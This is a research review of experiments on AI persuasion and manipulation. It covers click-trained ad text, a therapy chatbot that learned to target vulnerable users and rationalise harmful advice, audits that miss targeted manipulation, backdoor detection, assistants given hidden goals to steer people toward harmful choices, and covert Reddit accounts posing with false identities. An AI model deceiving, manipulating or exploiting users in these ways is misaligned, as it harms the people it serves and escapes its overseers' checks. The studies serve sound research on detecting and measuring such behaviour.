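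Meta has used data on clicks to train AdLlama, a language model for the tool in its advertising software that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They took pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which of the two had the higher click rate. They also tried training a reward model to predict the click rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

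AdLlama, which has 7 billion adjustable values, then learned to write texts with high values of

*r* − β × KL − α × length

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and KL measures how far the model's writing has drifted from that of its earlier version. The numbers β and α set the penalties for drift and length. The length penalty was needed because the model tended to write too much without it. Like the rejection fine-tuning loss, this formula has no separate term for whether the advertisement is true.

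For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. The experiment compared AdLlama with another model, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do.

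Some of the increase may also have come from having more versions to select from. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 versions of their advertisements, compared with 16.8 in the other group, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, and the best version in a larger set tends to perform better.

The experiment shows that training on clicks works outside a simulation, but it is poor evidence for or against manipulation. Its main outcomes were clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and versions, which can't show whether the texts became less accurate. Advertisers also had to approve every text before it ran, which may have removed some false claims, since a shop owner knows whether the watch case is silicone. They had less reason to reject claims that were merely exaggerated.

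### Whether anyone notices

OpenAI's users noticed the flattery quickly because it was extreme. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked at less obvious cases in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one, and asked which reply they preferred and whether they saw anything manipulative.

Participants readily noticed replies that pretended to professional authority, pushed a commercial interest or asked for private information. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness used to steer them, or mistook them for normal chatbot behaviour, particularly when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some people recognised a manipulative reply and still preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. If such people rate replies in a real product, they will reward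 manipulation that hasn't fooled them.

The study probably overstates how much manipulation people notice in everyday use. Participants saw a neutral alternative next to each manipulative reply and had been asked to look for problems, whereas a chatbot user normally sees one reply and is thinking about other things. Because the study had 34 participants, it is better evidence of which kinds of manipulation people miss than of how often they miss them.

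Automated audits can cover many more conversations. *DarkBench*, for example, tests chatbots for behaviours such as flattering users and favouring particular brands. People wrote the first examples, a language model helped to produce more, and another model judges the replies. Shi and colleagues point out that this method leaves out how users interpret the replies. An audit can also miss manipulation aimed at only some users if its prompts don't contain the clue that triggers it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse on standard tests of flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

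Examining a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. The method did little better than guessing on their own model, which had become misleading without anyone intending it.

### What simulated users can establish

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weakness into their simulation. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn to target vulnerable users even when they are a tiny minority, but it is not evidence that 2% of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink. The researchers also acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a risky action always had a good experience that improved their later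 ratings.

Simulated audiences can also respond to things that people don't, as the imitation player in the reward game may have done. El and Zou say their model may have won votes by writing in a style that GPT-4o-mini votes for more often. Their human check reduces this concern for sales, but they did not check elections or social media. Real customers can also look up a claim, return a product and leave an angry review, which would make invented claims less rewarding over time.

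Wen and colleagues offer better evidence about people, because human evaluators judged the answers and the researchers knew which ones were wrong. But evaluators with a few minutes per question differ from users who have grown to rely on a chatbot. None of these studies both trained a model on live feedback from real users and reliably measured whether it deceived them. Training a therapy chatbot this way would be unethical, but a researcher could run the experiment with low-stakes purchases. Shoppers would read a model's product descriptions and choose what to buy. The researcher would train one version of the model on those choices and another on how satisfied the shoppers were a week after the product arrived. If invented details made shoppers more likely to buy but no more satisfied later, the first version should invent more of them than the second.

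### Where the skill lies

The developers in these experiments didn't need to know which human weakness their models would exploit, and the training process didn't represent one either. For each product, the only feedback in rejection fine-tuning was which of two pitches had won. With 1,024 products, that is at most 1,024 yes-or-no answers, or 128 bytes, about as much as a short sentence of plain text. This is too little to teach a model to write a sales pitch, so the training could only make some of the model's existing ways of writing more common.

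The process required almost no psychological knowledge and fairly little computing. El and Zou estimate that all their reported experiments took about 75 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, excluding the simulated audience and the content checks, for which they paid OpenAI. But the process depended on a model that could already write well, and building that model took far more computing.

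Teaching the models what the audience was thinking added surprisingly little. In direct contests, models trained with text feedback, which included 20 written comments for every pair of messages, beat models trained only on the winning messages by an average of 0.2 percentage points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. When El and Zou tried both methods on GPT-4o-mini, the extra training didn't clearly help. Understanding an audience better may be more useful in a long conversation than in a single paragraph.

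The trained models show some skill of their own. Wen and colleagues' model could defend wrong answers to new questions well enough to mislead people it had never encountered. This takes more than a memorised trick, though it may not require any idea of what the reader believes. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot could recognise vulnerable users and change its advice to suit them, a simple form of modelling the individual. The favourite-colour result suggests that it needed only a clue that predicted ratings, not an understanding of why someone might be easy to influence.

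When Williams and colleagues asked the therapy chatbot to reason before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's benefit. Sometimes it also proposed deceiving users for their own good. Models' written reasoning often fails to reflect how they reached an answer, so even statements that look like a plan to manipulate people don't settle whether the model had one. The researchers prefer to call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model justifies whatever training has rewarded.

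It therefore makes sense to credit the trained model with skill only where its influence carries over to new people and situations, and to credit the training process with very little skill. A researcher could test for deeper skill by telling El and Zou's trained models that the next readers will check every figure against the source. If a model kept inventing figures, it would only be repeating a habit that had won votes, but if it stopped for these readers and continued for others, it would be using a representation of its audience.

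## Persuasion in conversation: human expertise against model size and training

A persuader in a conversation can hear an objection and answer it, while a web page may show every visitor the same text. If insight into people helps with persuasion at all, it should help in conversation. Researchers can test this directly by having novices, experts and language models argue for the same position with similar people.

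In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which AI or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which limited their freedom to pick favorable results afterwards. AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested, including champion debaters.

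### Five groups of people

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Software assigned each participant a partner at random on arrival, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a program. The AI models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. Each effect in the table is the difference in final ratings between participants who talked to a given group of persuaders and the control group, adjusted for the starting ratings and the issue.

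| Persuaders | Preparation | Base pay per hour | Shift against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people (132) | None | £12 | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | A career in fundraising; a week's notice of the issues | £140 | 6.9 pp |
| Tournament winners (87) | About 13 conversations during the tournament | £24 | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | Years of competition; 8 hours of paid research; 5 practice conversations | £30 | 8.3 pp |
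| The same debaters after coaching (43) | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | £30 | 9.7 pp |
| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | – | 13.9 pp |

To select the tournament winners, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,154 ordinary online workers compete over four rounds and invited roughly the most persuasive tenth to the main experiment. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations during their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policy positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

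This expertise added surprisingly little. Lay people with no preparation had 57% of the debaters' effect, a gap of 3.6 pp. AI led the debaters by 6.0 pp in the experiment where they competed directly, and by 4.6 pp across three pooled experiments. The 3.6 pp gap probably overstates the value of skill, because the debaters also had higher pay, larger prizes and time to prepare. The canvassers' long experience did not put them ahead of people with 13 practice conversations, though canvassers presumably do most of their persuading out loud. The figures for canvassers, tournament winners and debaters are uncertain enough that their order in the table could be due to chance.

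Individuals within a group didn't differ much either. Across the groups, the standard deviation between persuaders was about 0.7 pp, and the researchers detected no real differences among the debaters. If lay people vary by 0.7 pp, a tournament that perfectly identified the best tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 pp. The winners led the random lay people by 2.5 pp, so practice and better pay may have contributed as much as talent.

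None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded AI's average. The highest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater. The statistical method pulls each estimate towards the group's average because most persuaders had only about 8 to 25 conversations, but the unadjusted estimates also gave no good evidence that anyone exceeded AI's average.

If the debaters had only lacked feedback, the coaching should have helped. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. It also showed them what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. In the researchers' direct comparison, their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (95%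 confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Longer training might do more, since eight hours is little time to change habits formed over an average of nine years of competition.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' length and speed.

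Delaying the messages was simple, but the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new limit each day:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the target average length, M is the average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the target were 51 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 60, the limit for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words.

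The throttled AI tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 pp, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the unrestricted AI did 4.2 pp better than the throttled one. Matching elite debaters at their own pace takes skill, but the advantage that no group of people could match seems to have come from how much the AI wrote and how fast.

Hackenburg and colleagues think volume matters because more text contains more checkable claims, such as a figure or a date. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the throttled AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect when measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 3 to 6 claims counts the same as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words. Throttling also lowered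 participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, about twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The throttled AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. People's claims may therefore be more persuasive individually than AI's, and one of the researchers' analyses weakly supports this (p = 0.07). The throttling also changed speed, length and the number of claims at once. Testing an AI that replied instantly but briefly, or slowly but at length, would help separate their effects.

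*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with lay people, who earned bonuses for success, at steering quiz takers towards a particular answer. Quiz takers gave that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's wording expressed more conviction, which Liu and colleagues thought might explain its lead. In the 2026 experiments, however, AI used fewer intensifying words than people did, and adjusting for signs of conviction did not reduce its advantage.

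The claim count also fits less well with another team's results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 participants, with arguments about the American minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. It 

took its instruction to argue with information from earlier work by Hackenburg's group. In the second experiment, this instruction did not make every model more persuasive. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people who took its side from 17.4 to 20.3 pp, but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers did not shift attitudes more. This finding doesn't directly contradict the 2026 comparison, because it used a language model's rating of how prominent the evidence was rather than a count of claims.

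### From opinions to money

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

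The difference of 14.7 pence is well established (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that donations of fractions of a pound may not predict real giving. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 each on average, and someone who gives away 20 pence of an unexpected bonus is not drawing on money they already had.

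AI may also have won this contest for a different reason. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI conversations to get British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the first, how much a version of the AI changed attitudes was almost unrelated to how many signatures it got (correlation 0.05). How much people felt they had learned predicted how far their attitudes moved (correlation 0.87), but not whether they signed. Information therefore seems to matter less for action than for opinion. The donation experiment had no throttled AI, so it doesn't test whether speed and volume helped there.

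### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. Among the roughly 69% who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 pp was statistically significant, though the researchers had not preregistered this part of the study. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

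More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In a 2025 experiment by several of the same researchers, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which reports election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, found that roughly a third remained after more than a month. In the expert comparison, about 14% of AI's effect remained after a much longer time. If the effect kept fading at the rate of the first month, almost nothing would be left by then. It therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, although the experiments used different models and issues.

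A lasting shift of two points on a 100-point scale is small for one person. Its persistence makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so ten months later. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage shrank as the questions went on, and Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had seen that Claude was unreliable.

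### Volume and judgement

AI's advantage may not depend on a bias at all. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people, but their data don't show which are correct. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

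Only the last of these is a cognitive bias. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of swaying a given reader, independently of the others. Five claims would then sway 23% of readers, 12 would sway 46% and 37 would sway 85%. Adding claims would sway many more readers even if nobody made an error of judgement, and the AI would not need to know which claim suited which reader.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson is less charitable, comparing the chatbots' style to the "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which one side makes claims faster than the other can assess them, according to Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian summary of her column. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. A Gish gallop makes that difficult because 14 minutes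 is too short for a person to inspect all 37 claims, even if they could inspect any one of them.

The results give this reading some support. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up (the correlation was 0.05). This shows that people couldn't detect the errors, but they may still have been thinking about the claims. Someone who can't check a figure during a chat can reasonably trust it if most such figures are right.

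The follow-up is some evidence that AI did not simply overwhelm people. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, but AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. The comparison is imprecise, though, because so little of the human persuaders' effect remained.

A researcher could test whether people mistake the number of claims for the strength of an argument by having an AI make the same five strong claims in every conversation and add 30 true but irrelevant ones in half of them. If people agreed more when the irrelevant claims were added, that would be evidence of the bias. Under this report's definition of manipulation, misrepresenting the facts can make a conversation manipulative whether or not this bias explains why people were persuaded.

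### How large the model must be

Early findings were mixed on how much larger models improve persuasion. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Anthropic in which each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. Another 2024 experiment compared 24 models and found diminishing returns to size, but participants read only a single message. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this work by describing size as an important predictor of persuasiveness, possibly with a ceiling. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that models could be as persuasive as people and did much better in conversation than with one-off messages, but it included only 12 effects.

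The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. They measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the open models, this is about six times the number of adjustable values in the model, multiplied by the number of words or word pieces in the training text. Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion adjustable values, took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, and the version with 405 billion took about 50 times as many.

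The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

shift = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points (pp) in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, doubling a 6 pp effect would take nearly 6,000 times as much compute. The gain per tenfold increase was slightly larger, at 1.83 pp, among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods, it was only 0.32 pp and may have been zero.

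Differences in this later training can outweigh differences in scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 percentage points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are thought to be the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both thought to be much larger. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change made the difference, or whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive.

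### Training a small model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive, first by training Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. This increased persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Their other method used a reward model to choose among replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The method is like testing many versions of a page and keeping the best, except that the effect of each version is predicted instead of measured.

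The method raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, so it matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Based on the fitted line, moving from the 8-billion to the 405-billion-parameter Llama would produce a similar gain of about 3 points. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

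A small open model wrote the replies, but the reward model that selected them was a version of GPT-4o, a large proprietary model. Training the small model to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect. The experiment shows that someone with a modest budget and access to a commercial model can get frontier-level persuasion from a weak writer, but not that a small model running on a laptop can achieve this alone. The reward model also needed records of tens of thousands of conversations with known results, which few campaigns have.

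Other research suggests that small models can improve by themselves. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make small models significantly more persuasive, though the test environments were built from records of human persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2022 system with at most 500 million parameters that achieved a donation rate of 67%. That rate alone doesn't show how many people would have donated anyway.

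For models that companies had already trained extensively, choosing among replies increased persuasion by only about 0.6 percentage points. The researchers suspect that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

Both projects measured opinions in Britain on the same kind of scale, so the models can be roughly compared with the human persuaders. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's effect of 6 pp falls between those of the random lay people and the professional canvassers. With the reward model, its effect was 9 pp, close to the elite debaters' 8.3 pp. The issues, instructions and control groups differed, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a small model from 2024 could already persuade about as well as a competent person in a text chat.

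### What persuasion cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a language model with web access check 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
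|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama) | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |

Instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue by giving information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions, opinions moved by 15.9 percentage points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

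The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. A model told to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones. Across the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama to invent information did not make it more persuasive either, though this test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

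The loss of accuracy may not be permanent. Among the open models with identical conversational training, larger ones were more accurate. In the 2026 comparison with experts, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### Newer models

Being better at other tasks does not reliably make a model more persuasive. In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Grok 4 was the least persuasive on both issues, although xAI reported that it scored roughly twice as high as a leading earlier model on a hard test of expert knowledge.

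Chen, Kalla and Le nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the models in their first experiment beat campaign videos, whereas an older Claude had only matched such videos in earlier research. On immigration, the persuasive effect was 20.3 pp for the models and 13.5 pp for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven exchanges. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation with a recent model can persuade more than an advertisement, but not how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the longer exchange.

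Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of conversation by comparing it with a 200-word message written by the same model. Talking to the model was more persuasive than reading its message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

### Getting people to talk

The expert comparison covers only typed conversations between strangers about British policy and one charity. A good canvasser may do better face to face, where a program's typing speed is no advantage, and a friend or doctor starts with trust that debaters and chatbots lack. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople or politicians. The chat also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Results from other countries suggest that AI can persuade people outside Britain too, although the size of the effect varies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*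 (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American election experiment, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

A more serious limit is that participants were paid, which kept them in the conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI has not been as persuasive in the real world as in studies because it can win a debate but can't make anyone listen. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is generally somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. That judgment is hard to check, since successful covert persuasion would leave few traces.

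In one experiment on unpaid people, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. Linch reports that the accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so their success was partly due to false identities. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, unlike most voters.

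Suppose a campaign contacts voters at random and one in 50 stays for a full conversation. An effect of 13.9 pp on those who stay averages 0.28 pp per voter contacted, and an effect of 1.9 pp several months later averages 0.04 pp. Doubling the persuader's effect on those who stay would double these averages, as would getting two voters in 50 to stay.

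## Whether psychological tactics and personal tailoring add to persuasion

The AI that beat the champion debaters had instructions to persuade with information. Its win would be surprising if skill in persuasion came from knowing psychological tactics and reading the other person. Here, a tactic is a named technique such as flattery or false urgency, and tailoring means using information about the recipient to choose a message. Researchers can test either one by adding it to a persuader and checking whether the persuader changes more minds.

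### A manipulator with and without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with one of three assistants, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half got financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the rest got emotional ones, such as how to deal with a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one option that suited the person described in the scenario and three that would harm them. One of the harmful fitness trackers, for example, had a low price but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the person's budget. Participants rated the four options, chatted with the assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again. Each person did this three times.

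The neutral assistant had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative one earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of eleven strategies from the psychological literature, with an example of each. The strategies included flattery, guilt, false urgency, invented evidence and undermining the user's confidence. The table shows the share of decisions with each outcome.

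| Decisions and assistant | Moved towards the best option | Kept the best option | Kept a harmful option | Moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: neutral | 31.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| Financial: manipulative | 5.3% | 9.6% | 23.7% | 61.4% |
| Financial: manipulative with list | 4.4% | 11.4% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Emotional: neutral | 28.2% | 37.6% | 21.4% | 12.8% |
| Emotional: manipulative | 11.7% | 25.2% | 20.7% | 42.3% |
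| Emotional: manipulative with list | 13.0% | 26.8% | 18.7% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the results section of a later revision of the paper. Sabour and colleagues' first version, from February 2025, gives the same shares for decisions that moved but swaps the two middle columns, so the shares listed here under keeping the best option appear there under keeping a harmful one. The abstracts of both versions differ from the results section on two of the financial groups, giving 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The results section is probably right, because its four outcomes add up to 100%.

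A hidden goal raised harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points, and the list of tactics had no measurable additional effect. But the experiment was too small to show that the list was useless. If every decision is treated as independent, the combined difference across both kinds of decision is about −1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to +8. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made three decisions. The ratings were also inconclusive. In the revised version, people who had talked to the assistant with the list rated its hidden target slightly higher in the financial scenarios and slightly lower in the emotional ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

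The list may even have made the assistant's influence easier to notice. In the financial group, 11 of the 38 people who talked to the assistant with the list mentioned afterwards that it seemed to be influencing them, compared with 5 of the 38 who talked to the one without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible, since some sales tactics are easy to recognise.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation by AI doesn't require sophisticated tactics or expertise. This is true of the person giving the instructions, who only had to state a goal, but the experiment doesn't show that the assistant succeeded without expertise of its own. Even without the list of tactics, the assistant had the user's personality scores and instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions before each reply. GPT-4o's training data presumably also covered flattery and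 false urgency, so the list may have added little.

Persuasion may not require hiding the motive. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less.

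Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of tactics in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, whose control group read slanted information cards. Two versions of Gemini 3 Pro had the same covert goal. The researchers told one to use manipulative cues, such as false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other no such instructions and told it not to deceive people or invent information. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight such cues, compared with 8.8% of the second's.

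On public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in any outcome, although the first used cues in more than three times as many replies. Both changed more minds than the cards did. In finance, the first version more often strengthened an existing leaning, but it was no better at getting people to change sides or to stake a bonus on their chosen investment. The tactics succeeded most clearly in health, where the first version got more people to switch their preference between two food supplements than either the other version or the cards did. Part of this advantage could come from the other version's instruction not to deceive. Neither version significantly affected whether people gave up part of their bonus to try the supplement.

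### Storytelling, moral reframing and plain information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* has a better test of individual tactics, with tens of thousands of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions for the model. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to provide plenty of facts and evidence, to use stories and personal experiences, to give evidence that people similar to the listener already agreed (social proof), or to argue in the style of a parliamentary debate. Two more were to link the policy to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing) and to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing, as some campaigners do on doorsteps (deep canvassing). The last instruction described all these tactics and let the model choose among them.

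Instructing the model to use information worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Averaged across the experiments, it gained 2.29 points over the basic instruction (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), while the next-best instruction gained 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81). Storytelling and social proof therefore added at most 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

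The same limit of 1.37 points applies to the instruction that described every tactic. Models that could choose from the whole list, including the use of information, did worse than models told to use information alone. This suggests that the models were poor at judging which tactic would work, or that mixing tactics took up space better used for facts. Unlike the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, this one was large enough to detect modest differences.

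This is weaker evidence about how well the tactics work when people use them. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes, which left little time for argument after a long series of questions. Deep canvassers also meet people face to face. Instructing a model to use information isn't always best either, since that nearly halved GPT-5's effect in the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le. But this evidence suggests that adding the best-known ideas from the psychology of persuasion to a campaign's chatbot would often have made it less persuasive.

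### Saying yes and doing it

The classic techniques of salespeople and fundraisers are meant to get people to agree to a request, so a chatbot's failure to change political opinions with moral reframing is weak evidence about whether they work. Psychologists have tested several of these techniques for decades.

In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader makes an excessive request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request that was the real aim. Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated it in 1975 by asking students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. All of them refused, but half then agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. When Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, the figures were 51% and 34%, so the technique still worked, but the difference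 was 17 percentage points instead of 33.

Feeley, Anker and Aloe pooled 35 years of such experiments in 2012. The correlation between using the technique and getting verbal agreement was about 0.13, which corresponds to a gain of about 13 percentage points when roughly half of people agree. The correlation with actually doing what was asked was about 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People may say yes to escape an awkward moment and then not follow through. The technique should therefore be more useful for getting a signature on the spot than for getting people to turn up later.

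The low-ball technique gets a person to agree and only then reveals the less attractive terms. Burger and Caputo's 2015 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.16 between the technique and compliance. The technique was most reliable when people had committed publicly, the same person made both requests, and the terms got only slightly worse. The effect can last beyond the conversation. In a small 1978 experiment, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take part in a study that started at seven in the morning. In the group asked to agree before hearing the start time, 56% agreed and 53% turned up. In the group told the time first, 31% agreed and 24% turned up.

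A shop that adds a handling fee at the last step of checkout follows the same sequence as low-balling, whether or not its designer has heard of the tactic.

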